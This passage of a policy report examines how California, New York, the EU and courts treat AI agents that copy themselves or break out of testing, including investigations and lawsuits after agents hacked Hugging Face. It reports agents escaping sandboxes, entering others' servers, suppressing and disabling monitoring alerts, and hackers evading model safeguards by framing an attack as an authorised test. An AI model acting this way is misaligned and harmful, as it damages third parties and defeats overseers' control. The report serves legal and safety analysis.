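The developer would not normally have to report this in California because, even if the copy counts as exfiltration or loss of control, it has caused no death or injury. It might have to report if the model had hidden the copy, for example by falsifying its logs, and this showed that a catastrophe had become materially more likely. The developer would then have 15 days, until 26 January, to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit would be 24 hours.

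The developer of the model that copied itself might still have broken SB 53 in another way. If its framework promised that no model could transfer weights without a named employee's permission, and it had never installed that control, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking that promise. A developer that had promised only "appropriate" security would face much less legal risk.

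New York probably wouldn't require a report either, since its amended law follows California's so closely. If the incident did qualify, the developer would have 72 hours to report it. That period begins when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that decided on 11 January would have until 14 January, but one that spent two weeks deciding would push its deadline back by two weeks. Illinois probably wouldn't require a report either, although from 2028 an auditor might find the copy and ask why the safeguards had failed.

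Of the four, the EU has the least certain duty to report this copy. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and this copy has caused none of these. The Code of Practice also asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model's exfiltration of its own weights, within five days. A transfer between two servers on the same network may not count as exfiltration, but a regulator could reasonably think it does if the weights moved from a heavily guarded store to an ordinary office server. A cautious signatory would report the copy by 16 January to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

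If the model instead copied itself to another company's server, the weights would have left the developer's control. A signatory to the Code would have to report a serious breach to the AI Office within five days, and this one would almost certainly be serious. A company that had not signed could argue that the Act's definition does not cover the event. In California and New York, the answer would stay the same as long as the copy injured nobody, caused no catastrophic damage and did not involve the kind of deception described in the law.

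| Law | Copy on the developer's own server | Copy on another company's server | If a report is due | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for a signatory to the Code | Probably no report, but arguable | Report | AI Office, within 5 days | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | No report, unless the model's deception qualifies | No report, unless the model's deception qualifies | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
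| New York RAISE Act | Probably no report | Probably no report | Office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours of the developer's decision | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The EU figure comes from dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The fines of 7% of turnover mentioned in some news reports are for other violations of the Act. For the developer in the example, 3% is $900 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The $1 million fine in California is about 18 minutes' revenue. That amount would hardly matter to the developer, though it might still dislike being the first to pay such a fine.

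The deadlines are also long compared with the speed of copying. At three new copies a week, a system would make about one more copy in 72 hours, two in five days and six in 15. Each deadline also starts only when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack nine days after the break-in began, so even under a 72-hour deadline, the report could have come as late as the twelfth day.

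A report in California would do little for the owner of the other server. The reporting section of SB 53, also reproduced by CounselStack, doesn't require the developer to warn the owner, and it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify companies. Secrecy is sensible for details that would help an attacker, but the office would be more useful if it passed on the signs of a copy, such as file names or network addresses, within hours.

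### The EU's first investigations

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, Reuters reported.

The AI Office used its investigatory powers for the first time in late August, when it sent formal requests for information about safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers can be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, and the office can test a model itself if the answers are insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later told dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,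 2026) reports that one question was whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The office also asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe, but accounts differ on when it first asked. Virkkunen dates the questions to 6 November in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), while Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* puts them in October.

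Virkkunen said the extra questions were needed because the companies' reports had not given the Commission an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, a problem that a duty to report cannot fix.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings to open in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). It had not found that either company broke the law.

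### Whether the EU's law covers testing

The companies' best defence is probably that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents escaped during tests of research models that the company did not plan to release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it would be a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

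A Commission official partly disagreed, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

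The Act's text partly supports each side. The exemption is broad and has no exception for accidents, which supports Scannell's position. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, and it would be odd if that duty covered nothing that happens in a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may rely on this duty by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument looks stronger when the model being tested is already on sale, because the developer already has duties under the Act for that model.

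Under either interpretation, the Act would probably not cover an unreleased model that copied itself to another server inside its developer's network. Under the official's interpretation, the Act would apply only after a copy had left that network and done something that affected the EU.

### What California has done

SB 53 has been less useful to California than the state's older laws. State officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attorney general opened an investigation anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*). California sued the company in November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of unfair business practices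 (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*).

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a possible breach of SB 53. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Under the law, breaking such a promise can become a legal problem for the company. The complaint came from outsiders reading public documents, not from a state inspector.

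The state is already reconsidering what companies must report. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to convene experts to recommend changes within two months. One proposal would add loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition of a critical safety incident, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Others would place independent reviewers inside AI companies and require an emergency shutoff for frontier models. A shutoff, like OpenAI's Control Room, could not reach a copy running its own weights on someone else's server.

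A month earlier, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would fill a more important gap than a shorter deadline would, because the deadline starts running when monitoring detects an incident. It would also make OpenAI's competitors do monitoring that OpenAI had already decided to do, which may be partly why OpenAI asked for it.

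### Are companies bound only by what they chose to write?

Critics of disclosure laws argue that they let companies set their own rules. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation adds in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations.

SB 53 makes companies keep the promises in their frameworks, but Anthropic and OpenAI no longer promise anything about a self-replication threshold. The law may even discourage precise promises, because a company that promises "no more than ten copies, all on these servers" can be fined for an eleventh copy. If it promises only "proportionate safeguards", it can usually interpret the phrase to fit what it did.

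SB 53 requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, including by people inside the company, and how they manage the risk that a model will get around oversight when used internally. But a weak plan can meet this requirement, since the state has no power to reject it on that ground.

Supporters reply that this is meant as a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with transparency and building the evidence that later regulation will need. Singer and colleagues call it "trust but verify" because companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. They accept that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

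The reply is persuasive about frameworks, because legislators in 2025 had little basis for choosing a replication threshold, but it is much weaker about incident reports. A law meant to collect evidence should cover escapes that injure nobody, since a state can learn from these with little harm done. Singer and colleagues' own example of a risk that has become real is models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases, which SB 53 normally doesn't require anyone to report.

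Checks on compliance should improve under two laws on independent auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed in September. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that one sets up a framework for audits and the other a state register of auditors, with standards for their independence. An auditor could test whether a promised control exists before a model gets past it, which whistleblowers and journalists can't reliably do. But an audit still compares a company with its own framework or with legal requirements that don't cover replication.

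The objection is weaker against the EU's law, which requires a developer to assess and reduce systemic risks even if its framework doesn't mention them. The Commission can also order the developer to add safeguards or withdraw a model from the market. This gives the AI Office a way to challenge a framework that ignores self-copying, but it has not yet used that power. The first case will also have to settle the dispute about testing.

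### Federal bills and China's rules

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives, would treat exfiltration of a model's weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was injured. The model that copied itself to another company's server would therefore trigger a report. The copy inside the developer's own network would trigger one only if an unapproved copy that the developer can still delete counts as loss of control. The bill would also create a public register of frontier developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong. Trahan has since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

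Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares it with two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. That is close to the power Amodei wants, but a release rule would not have applied to the research models that attacked Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice an unapproved copy of a model before it left the network. Most of the act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

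Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. As with the Beijing red line on self-copying, it would be hard to decide when a system counts as having a banned trait. None of these four proposals had become law by early December 2026.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework (2024), written by the country's cybersecurity standards committee, addresses self-replication more directly than any of the American laws. It lists AI replicating itself and acquiring outside resources among the ways people could lose control. The framework is guidance and carries no penalty. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services offered to the public and exempt models that a company develops but does not release. This leaves much the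 same gap as the EU's exemption for research.

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, including Chinese developers, and its duties for models with systemic risk apply even when the weights are published. The AI Office has already sent requests to several Chinese companies, so it may be the first regulator to ask one of them how it tests for self-copying. It could do so most easily for their largest models, because the small ones that run on a single chip are the least likely to be classed as having systemic risk, even though they are the easiest to copy.

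## Who is liable when no person ordered the copying

A developer that publishes its safety framework and reports an incident on time can still face a claim for clean-up costs from the owner of the server where a copy turned up. If no person ordered the copying, it is unclear who should pay, and one well-known philosophical argument implies that nobody should.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, developed the argument for machines that go on learning while people use them:

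1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation, and often the user can't either.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for what the machine does in that situation.

With an ordinary product, the instructions divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the user. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine upsets this division because neither knows everything it may do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had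 changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

The same reasoning seems to fit an agent that copies itself during a surge in traffic. The employee who installed it did not expect it to find a password and enter another firm's server, and the model's developer knew even less about that server. Matthias adds that a software agent acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not learn of a fault until much later.

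Blame plausibly requires control, since it would be unfair to condemn someone for an event they could neither foresee nor prevent. But liability, the duty to pay for harm or put it right, often does not require control. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. Many American states make dog owners pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and so moves too quickly from "nobody deserves blame" to "nobody has to pay".

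Whether anyone can foresee the machine's behaviour depends on how precise the forecast has to be. Matthias considers statistics useless here, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly does not rule out an error by one of them. This is the weakest step in the argument. A fireworks manufacturer that knows three in a hundred of its rockets misfire can decide whether to sell them without knowing which ones will. Zhang and colleagues' finding that most of their agents sometimes made too many copies under heavy load is the same kind of knowledge. An operator who gives such an agent control of a cluster can foresee that it may make too many copies, even if not when. Matthias himself argues that systems that learn by trial and error unavoidably make errors, so anyone who installs one has reason to expect them.

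People also have more control over today's agents than over Matthias's lift. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so a developer can test the same model that customers will use, although its behaviour still varies with the harness and the task. The operator decides which machines and passwords the agent can access. Matthias objects that nobody would need such machines if a human expert could supervise each one. That is a good objection to checking every command, but it doesn't apply to limiting where an agent can install software.

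Even if nobody is responsible for a particular copy, somebody chose to build, test, release or run the system that made it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without advertising their dangers, but treats this as a separate issue. The law usually focuses on such choices, because courts can judge the decision to take a risk without asking who controlled each result. A smaller gap in liability remains where everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have expected that kind of harm. After the experiments and break-ins of 2025 and 2026, a developer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected unapproved copying.

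### A worm that copied itself too often

An American court dealt with a self-copying program long before AI agents existed. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a worm to demonstrate weak security on computer networks, and released it from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise its origin. Morris did not want the worm to clog the machines it reached, so he programmed it to check whether a computer already had a copy and normally move on if it did. Administrators could have blocked the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he also programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having one.

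Morris expected restarts, typically every week or two, to clear the copies from an infected computer, but he greatly underestimated how often copies elsewhere would contact it. A computer contacted 70 times between restarts would collect about 10 extra copies, and one contacted 7,000 times would collect about 1,000. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was too congested to deliver them in time.

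A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The provision covered anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes losses of at least $1,000. Morris appealed, arguing that the government also had to prove he intended to cause the damage. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The judges noted that the 1984 version of the law had required knowledge of both the access and the harm, whereas the 1986 version applied "intentionally" only to the access.

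Morris also argued that he had at most misused permitted access, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges disagreed, because the worm exploited flaws in other programs and guessed passwords to enter computers where he had no account. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the cost of supervision.

Someone who deliberately sends a self-copying program into other people's computers therefore cannot escape conviction by showing that it spread further than planned. A criminal who orders an AI agent to spread is in much the same position, even if the agent chooses its own targets and methods, because Morris did not select every computer individually either.

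### When nobody meant to break in

An agent that nobody told to spread is a harder case because nobody had the intent that led to Morris's conviction. The employee who installed the agent wanted to keep a service running. The agent entered the other firm's server, but a prosecutor cannot charge software. In the New York University Law Review, Kerr observes that most unauthorised-access laws require a person to know both that they are accessing a computer and that they lack authorisation, so carelessness is not enough. According to the Senate report that the Second Circuit quoted, Congress meant to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

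Congress has since reworded the provision that Morris broke. In the version reproduced in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, one offence requires a person to knowingly transmit a program and intentionally cause damage with it, and another still requires intentional access. Neither fits an operator whose agent copied itself unexpectedly. That may change if the operator discovers the copy on a stranger's server and keeps using it, because it can no longer plead ignorance.

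A lawsuit against OpenAI will test how much a company has to know to be liable. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued the company on 29 September, alleging that it knew hundreds of its agents were out of control (Atkins, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, 2026). The suit relies partly on California's Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. LASST argues that developers cannot avoid the consequences "just by claiming that 'an AI did it'" (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, 2026).

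That is a fair answer to the responsibility gap, but it may not succeed under a computer-misuse law, because the main offences in the California act require a person to act knowingly. Some OpenAI staff noticed in May that agents had reached the internet, but the people who let the tests resume in July did not understand what the earlier signs meant. A court would have to decide whether the combined knowledge of different employees counts as the company's knowledge. LASST may also have to show that it is entitled to sue, since the servers belonged to Hugging Face.

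### Negligence and defective products

Negligence law does not require anyone to have intended the copying. The owner of the server would have to show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if

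B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that restricting an agent to approved machines costs $20,000, and that without the restriction there is a 1% chance of an escape that costs other people $5 million. The expected loss is $50,000, so leaving out the restriction is careless. If the copies could reach ten firms and cause the same loss at each before anyone noticed, the expected loss would be $500,000. Self-copying therefore raises the standard of care, because one failure can harm many people.

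Courts seldom have such precise figures, and usually look at what the defendant knew and which precautions were available. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it had "failed to confirm" that its testing environment was isolated as intended. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. A precaution that a company's own experts recommended is strong evidence of what reasonable care required.

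Strict product liability goes further, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint filed the month before the Hugging Face attack, alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. It also alleges "negligent undertaking", which generally means taking on a task for other people's protection and doing it carelessly. A developer that publicly undertook to monitor its agents for unapproved copies, and did it badly, might face such a claim from someone who had relied on the monitoring.

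Product liability law does not fit self-copying well. OpenAI had not supplied its research models to anyone as products. American courts have also not settled when software counts as a product. Strict liability usually covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, and a copy that quietly uses another firm's chips and electricity causes mostly financial loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software, but only individuals can claim compensation under it, so the firm whose server hosts the copy could not.

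### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose claims that do not depend on who intended the break-in. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state's suit, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Neither claim is under SB 53, which is unsurprising because officials had already concluded that the attack did not meet that law's reporting threshold.

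California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems and misled the public about how safe its testing was. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped.

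A public nuisance is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The usual example is a factory whose fumes drift over a town. The owner can be liable without having wanted the fumes to spread, and a court can order a change before they make more people ill. Nuisance is therefore a promising claim against someone whose system keeps copying itself. The claim is difficult for California because the best-documented victim is a single company. The state therefore points to the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users, which it says outweighs the value of unsafe testing. It also cites other incidents, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026.

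OpenAI allegedly told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK explains that the figure counts cases that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The incidents the state has described involve unauthorised access, not self-copying.

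Bonta's office also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment, the Los Angeles Times reports. OpenAI said that agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". Both statements can be true, since the state is suing over the decision to run the tests, not over each command the agents sent.

California wants a court order to stop the alleged violations, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of related profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left room to add 100 more. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named defendants, the penalties would come to

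80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

A company with $30 billion in annual revenue earns that amount in about seven minutes. The total could be far larger if the court counted the people OpenAI had misled, as California courts have sometimes done in other cases. If it counted 100,000 people, each defendant could owe up to $250 million.

The court order may matter more than the money. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that California wants the order to ensure that OpenAI develops and tests its models safely. "Safely" would need a definition, or the judge would struggle to apply it, as with any vague guideline. Florida's attorney general has asked a different court for an order that would be easier to check. It would ban the development of new OpenAI models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to the National Law Review.

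In its statement to NPR, OpenAI complained that California was singling it out for a problem that all the leading developers have found. It also points to steps it has taken since the attack, such as publishing technical and independent reports, notifying the affected organisations and strengthening its safeguards. These steps could persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they have little bearing on whether the original testing was lawful. It is also a weak defence that other companies have the same problem. This makes OpenAI look less unusual, but it also makes the danger easier to foresee, and a court can find that a whole industry has been careless.

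The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. In its complaint, quoted by The Vanguard USA, the state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The court has not ruled on any of the state's claims.

### When a safety promise becomes deceptive

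A government can use deception law to enforce a company's voluntary promise. Suppose a company's safety framework states that its agents cannot start copies of themselves outside approved servers, and the company advertises this to customers. If the company never built that control, the statement is false, and a regulator can act against the company even though no law requires a limit on copying.

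The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Since 1983, the FTC has treated a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone, so deception is easier to prove than the intention required in the Morris case.

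The FTC has been looking into AI developers since the summer of 2026. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legally enforceable requests for information. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and plans to send demands to other organisations later. The agency is gathering information about possible violations and has not publicly accused either company of deception.

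The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) urged the FTC in *In re OpenAI* (2024) to investigate OpenAI for unfair and deceptive practices. EPIC argued that OpenAI was responsible both for its own conduct and for giving other companies the means to commit such practices through its models. If the FTC accepted the second claim, a developer might be held responsible when a customer used its model to sell an unsafe self-copying agent.

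Deception law may not help the owner of an invaded server, because it protects people whom a company misled, and the owner may never have read the company's promises. A company can also withdraw a promise, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their thresholds for replication, and it is not normally legally bound by the promise afterwards. The FTC's power over unfair practices fits the owner better, because it covers substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. For a first violation of Section 5, however, the FTC usually has to obtain an order against the company and can seek fines only if the company breaks that order.

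More seriously, this kind of enforcement may punish candour. The count of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California also cites the company's disclosure that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that the state holds against OpenAI its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. A competitor that investigated and published less would have given the state less to quote. In September OpenAI said it would disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", and that commitment may have increased its legal risk.

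As under SB 53, vague promises are also safer than precise ones, because it is harder to prove that a company broke them.

The worry about candour is only partly justified. Admitting a failure is not deceptive, and a company that reveals a missing control is in trouble because it promised that control. Silence is also risky, because leaving out an important fact can mislead people. California is suing partly over what OpenAI allegedly withheld. Regulators could reduce the remaining disincentive to disclose by seeking lower penalties when a company reports an incident before anyone else discovers it.

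Deception law cannot fix vague promises, because a company that promises almost nothing has little to break. A legislature would have to require a specific statement, such as whether the company limits where its agents can run and how it tests that limit. Deception law could then deal with false statements.

### Developer, publisher or user

The law treats the people behind a self-copying system differently depending on what they controlled. The table assumes that an agent has copied itself onto another firm's server and caused damage there.

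| Possible defendant | Negligence | Product liability | Computer-misuse law | Deception law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Strong if the agent escaped from the developer's own tests | Possible for a released model, unlikely for one still in research | Weak unless staff knew of the break-in and let it continue | Strong if the developer promised a control it did not have |
| Publisher of open weights | Difficult, because others choose the harness, task and permissions | Uncertain, especially for a free download | Very weak | Weak unless the publisher made specific safety claims |
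| User who ran the agent | Usually the strongest claim | Normally none, because the user did not supply the product | Strong if the user ordered it to spread, otherwise weak | Seldom relevant |

The user is the natural first target. In the earlier example, the company that installed the agent gave it a task, connected it to the network and could have restricted it to approved machines. The experiments on overuse had shown that a broad instruction to keep a service running can lead to extra copies. The company's best defence, though weaker since July 2026, would be that the agents in those experiments stayed on machines they were allowed to use, while this one broke into someone else's.

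The developer of a closed model may share the blame, because it can cut off a customer's agent that has copied only its harness. The developer would be careless to ignore clear signs that an agent is spreading. When the developer runs the agent itself, as OpenAI did, it is also the user and cannot shift responsibility to anyone else.

A publisher of open weights can argue that it did not know who would run the model and had no control after the download, since it could not switch off a copy. But publishing was a deliberate and irreversible choice, and the publisher could have tested beforehand whether the model would copy itself. A plaintiff would still have to show that the release caused the particular harm, even though somebody else chose the harness and gave the agent its permissions. If a criminal removed the model's safeguards and ordered it to spread, a court might well treat the criminal's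 actions as the real cause.

These rules give developers an incentive to publish a model's weights and give up control, because a company that keeps the model on its own servers, monitors it and can stop it faces greater liability. This resembles Matthias's conclusion that responsibility shrinks as control does. It would be a poor rule for self-copying systems, because giving up control makes later copies so hard to stop. Courts could avoid this result by judging the decision to publish by what the publisher knew at the time.

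Legislation could settle the matter more directly. According to Transformer's comparison of federal bills, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Copying that nobody ordered is clearly an unintended action, and the owner of an invaded server is a third party. If the final text did not require proof of carelessness, the owner would not have to identify which precaution the developer had missed.

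Liability would depend largely on whose intention counts. When a criminal orders an open-weight agent to spread, the criminal intends the copying but the developer does not. If the developer's intention counts, the developer could have to pay for crimes committed with its model years later. If the user's intention counts, the developer would escape liability in the cases likely to do the most damage. The drafters would also have to say whether a model still belongs to its original developer after someone else has retrained it.

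Liability without proof of carelessness would give the developer of a closed model a good reason to pay for monitoring and containment, because preventing escapes could reduce the damages it owed. Publishers of open weights, by contrast, can do little about a model once it is public, so their main choices would be to test it more thoroughly beforehand, buy insurance or not publish it. A small publisher might be unable to pay for the harm from a large outbreak, and a foreign one might have few assets that an American court could reach.

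## Enforcing rules against copies outside a developer's control

To remove a copy of an AI system, someone has to find the machine it runs on and have both the technical access and the legal right to wipe it. The developer usually has neither once the copy has moved to a machine the developer doesn't own. A court can order a company to pay for the damage its agent caused, but the payment does not remove the copy.

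### What a fine, recall or court order can reach

A fine may deter other companies, but it does not stop a copy that is already running. A recall can work well for a closed model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide, and it lifted the order 18 days later, according to the newsletter AI Central. Anthropic could obey because it controlled access to the models. Such an order would also cut off any copies that still relied on those models. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall weights that people or agents have already stored.

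A court order binds the people it names, and it is hard to know whom to name when a copy is on a stranger's server. Even if the company that deployed the original finds the copy, it might break the law by deleting files on another firm's machine without permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, concludes that no party could enforce a shutdown once a population of such copies is loose. It adds that the copies' actions would be attributable to the organisation that first deployed the agent. That organisation could therefore be the right one to fine even if it is unable to stop the copies.

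The owner of the server has the right to wipe it but often doesn't know that anything is wrong. In *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the U.S. Department of Justice found that owners of computers infected with PlugX, a spying program that hackers backed by the Chinese state have used for years, are typically unaware of the infection, even though security companies have published reports about PlugX.

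National borders make enforcement harder. The chain of copies in Palisade's experiment passed through four countries in under three hours, and a judge in one of those countries could not normally authorise police to alter a machine in another.

Some operators will also ignore any rule. In July 2026, suspected Chinese-linked hackers attacked Taiwanese government systems with agents built on two free harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes. AI Central reports that the hackers got past the models' safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised security test. Over four days, the agents compromised 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The hackers were already breaking serious laws, so a limit on the number of copies would hardly have deterred them.

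### How fast defenders would have to work

Legal deadlines matter more when each copy can make others. Suppose that the number of copies doubles every three days and nobody removes any. After t days the number is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/3)

where N₀ is the number at the start.

| Time before anyone acts | Growth | Copies, if there were 10 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1.26-fold | About 13 |
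| 72 hours | 2-fold | 20 |
| 15 days | 32-fold | 320 |

These are the reporting periods in California and New York. A developer that took all 15 days that California ordinarily allows could be reporting a problem 32 times as large as the one it found.

The doubling time is an assumption. In an October 2026 post on household devices, Anthropic expected a slow replicator "with a doubling time of days", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). Nobody has measured such growth on the open internet. The Toronto worm spread at a roughly steady rate before levelling off.

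A doubling time of three days corresponds to a growth rate of

ln 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.23 per day.

To make the population shrink, defenders have to remove copies at a higher rate than this. It is the earlier condition, λ_spawn against λ_takedown, with both rates counted per copy. If every copy is equally likely to be found at any moment, the average copy must survive for less than

1 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 4.3 days.

Slower removal still helps. If the average copy lasted ten days, the population would double about every five days instead of every three, and would grow sevenfold rather than 32-fold in 15 days. If defenders instead removed 90% of the copies in one day and then stopped, the remaining copies would restore the original number in ten days.

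### What has worked against botnets

The closest precedent is the botnet, a network of hijacked devices that carries out its operator's orders. Police and security companies have disrupted many botnets and sometimes removed the malicious program from the devices.

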